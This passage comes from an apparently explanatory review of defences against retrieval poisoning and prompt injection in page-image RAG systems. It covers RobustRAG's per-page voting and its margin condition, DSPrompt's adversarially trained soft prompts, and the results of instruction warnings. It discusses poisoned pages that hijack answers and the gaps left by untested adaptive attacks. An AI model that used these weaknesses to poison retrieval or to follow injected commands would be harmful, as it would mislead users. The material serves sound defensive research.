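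Shereen and colleagues did not build an adaptive attack for this defence. An attacker could optimise one page for many wordings of the same question, but this would probably be difficult within the same perturbation budget, because the researchers' attack on five related queries seldom worked with ColPali. It would be easier for an attacker willing to change the page visibly, as Zhuang and colleagues' success with groups of ten similar questions suggests.

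### Answering from each page separately

If the generator reads all the pages together, one poisoned page can influence how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this by splitting the retrieved passages into groups, answering the question from each group separately, and combining the answers. A poisoned passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

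Suppose a system retrieves five pages for the energy question, one of them poisoned, and treats each page as its own group. The table shows the answers in two cases.

| Page | Three pages hold the true answer | One page holds the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine page 1 | Noon | Noon |
| Genuine page 2 | Noon | I don't know |
| Genuine page 3 | Noon | I don't know |
| Genuine page 4 | I don't know | I don't know |
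| Poisoned page | 3 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
| Result | Noon wins, 3 to 1 | Tie, 1 to 1 |

In the first case, the attacker can't change the outcome, whatever the poisoned page contains. In the second, the system has no way to determine which answer is right. If the only useful page had ranked fifth, the poisoned page would have replaced it, and the system would have answered "3 p.m." with no other retrieved page to contradict it.

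For simple voting, the condition for a guaranteed result is:

$$v_1-v_2>m$$

Here $m$ is the number of poisoned pages, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the genuine pages that remain. Each poisoned page can add one vote to the runner-up, so the leader is safe if its margin, $v_1 - v_2$, is greater than $m$. In the first case the margin is 3 and $m$ is 1, so the result is safe. In the second case both are 1, so the margin is too small.

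Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but it would treat "noon" and "Generation peaked at noon" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore ignores "I don't know" answers and extracts keywords from the rest. It counts each keyword once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating "3 p.m." on the poisoned page. The system keeps the keywords that appear often enough and prompts the model to answer from those, without the passages.

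For long answers, where keywords lose too much information, RobustRAG can combine the groups' predictions for each token by adding up the probabilities they assign to each candidate. No group can assign a token a probability above 1, so a poisoned passage has limited influence.

Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG reduced the success of two kinds of attack on text passages from over 90% to about 10%. They also proved that 38% of its answers on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, would remain correct whatever the malicious passages contained. Their evaluation mainly assumes one malicious passage among ten.

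Shereen and colleagues overstate the defence when they concede that majority voting could easily detect their attack because they insert only one page. Xiang and colleagues point out that a robust answer is possible only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones, and in the AI collection each query has exactly one relevant page. Voting there would often end in a tie, unless the generator could also draw the answer from its training or another source. Voting should work better on the ESG collection, where queries have more relevant pages on average. A tie still has some value, because the system can show the user both answers and their source pages.

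Isolation also removes a benefit of reading five pages together. If an altered page was built to control the generator on its own, the generator now reads it alone again, although the page controls only one vote.

The loss in accuracy depends on the questions. Shereen and colleagues describe RobustRAG's accuracy loss without an attack as significant, but on RealtimeQA RobustRAG scored 71% and the undefended system scored 69%. Isolation is more likely to reduce accuracy when an answer needs facts from several pages. Putting more pages in each group helps with this but leaves fewer votes, and a single group containing every page offers no protection.

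With five separate pages, the system makes five model calls plus one to write the final answer. If the first five run at the same time, the user waits for two rounds of calls instead of six.

Voting needs only the generator's answers, not a transcript of the pages, so it should also work on page images, though nobody seems to have published a test of this. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a newer defence that also looks for agreement among retrieved documents and has provable guarantees. With no attack, it matched the undefended system's 82% accuracy on MS-MARCO, but this test also used text.

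### Making the retriever harder to fool

Another approach changes the retriever so that a poisoned item no longer ranks highly. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) inserts a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, into each layer of an existing retriever without changing its original weights.

The defender trains these vectors against a simulated attacker. At each step, the attacker builds the strongest poisoned item it can for the current retriever, and the defender adjusts the vectors to push that item down the ranking. Another term in the loss keeps the embeddings of benign queries and documents close to their original positions. The operator then re-embeds the whole collection with the modified retriever.

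The table gives results on four collections. The last column is the share of answers under attack that matched those from a clean collection.

| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DSPrompt | Answers preserved by DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 81% | 7% | 93% |
| ImageNet | 63% | 4% | 95% |
| WebQA | 87% | 1% | 80% |
| InfoSeek | 60% | 12% | 70% |

Training did not include the types of attack used on WebQA and InfoSeek, so the defence seems to have learned more than how to recognise one attack. The average time per query rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds.

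These tests used collections of photographs paired with captions, not document pages, and the retrievers were CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. The generator received only the retrieved captions, so the experiment doesn't test whether an altered picture can control an answer. A large improvement on CLIP doesn't show that soft prompts would help ColPali or GME.

Liu and colleagues also did not adapt any of the attacks to the finished DSPrompt defence. On Places365 and ImageNet, they used an attack that its designers had adapted to get past RoCLIP, an older defence included for comparison. The comparison between the two defences is unfair because only RoCLIP faced an attack adapted to it. Training against a simulated attacker should help DSPrompt resist new attacks, but a real attacker can take many more steps than the simulated one did.

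Other recent defences for image collections work on the retrieved evidence. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) uses prompts to produce several candidate answers and decide whether to trust the text, the images, both or neither. It needs no training, but it assumes that text accompanies the images, which is true of a page-image system only if the operator keeps a transcript. IRAG, which Liu and colleagues describe as a concurrent defence, compares several retrieved references and depends on some of them repeating the same information. Like voting, it would have little to compare when only one page holds the answer.

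The simplest option is a warning in the generator's instructions. Chen and colleagues told models that commands inside document images do not come from the user. No single defence they tested, including this one, brought the attack's success close to zero on all three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), even though the attacker had not adapted to the defences.
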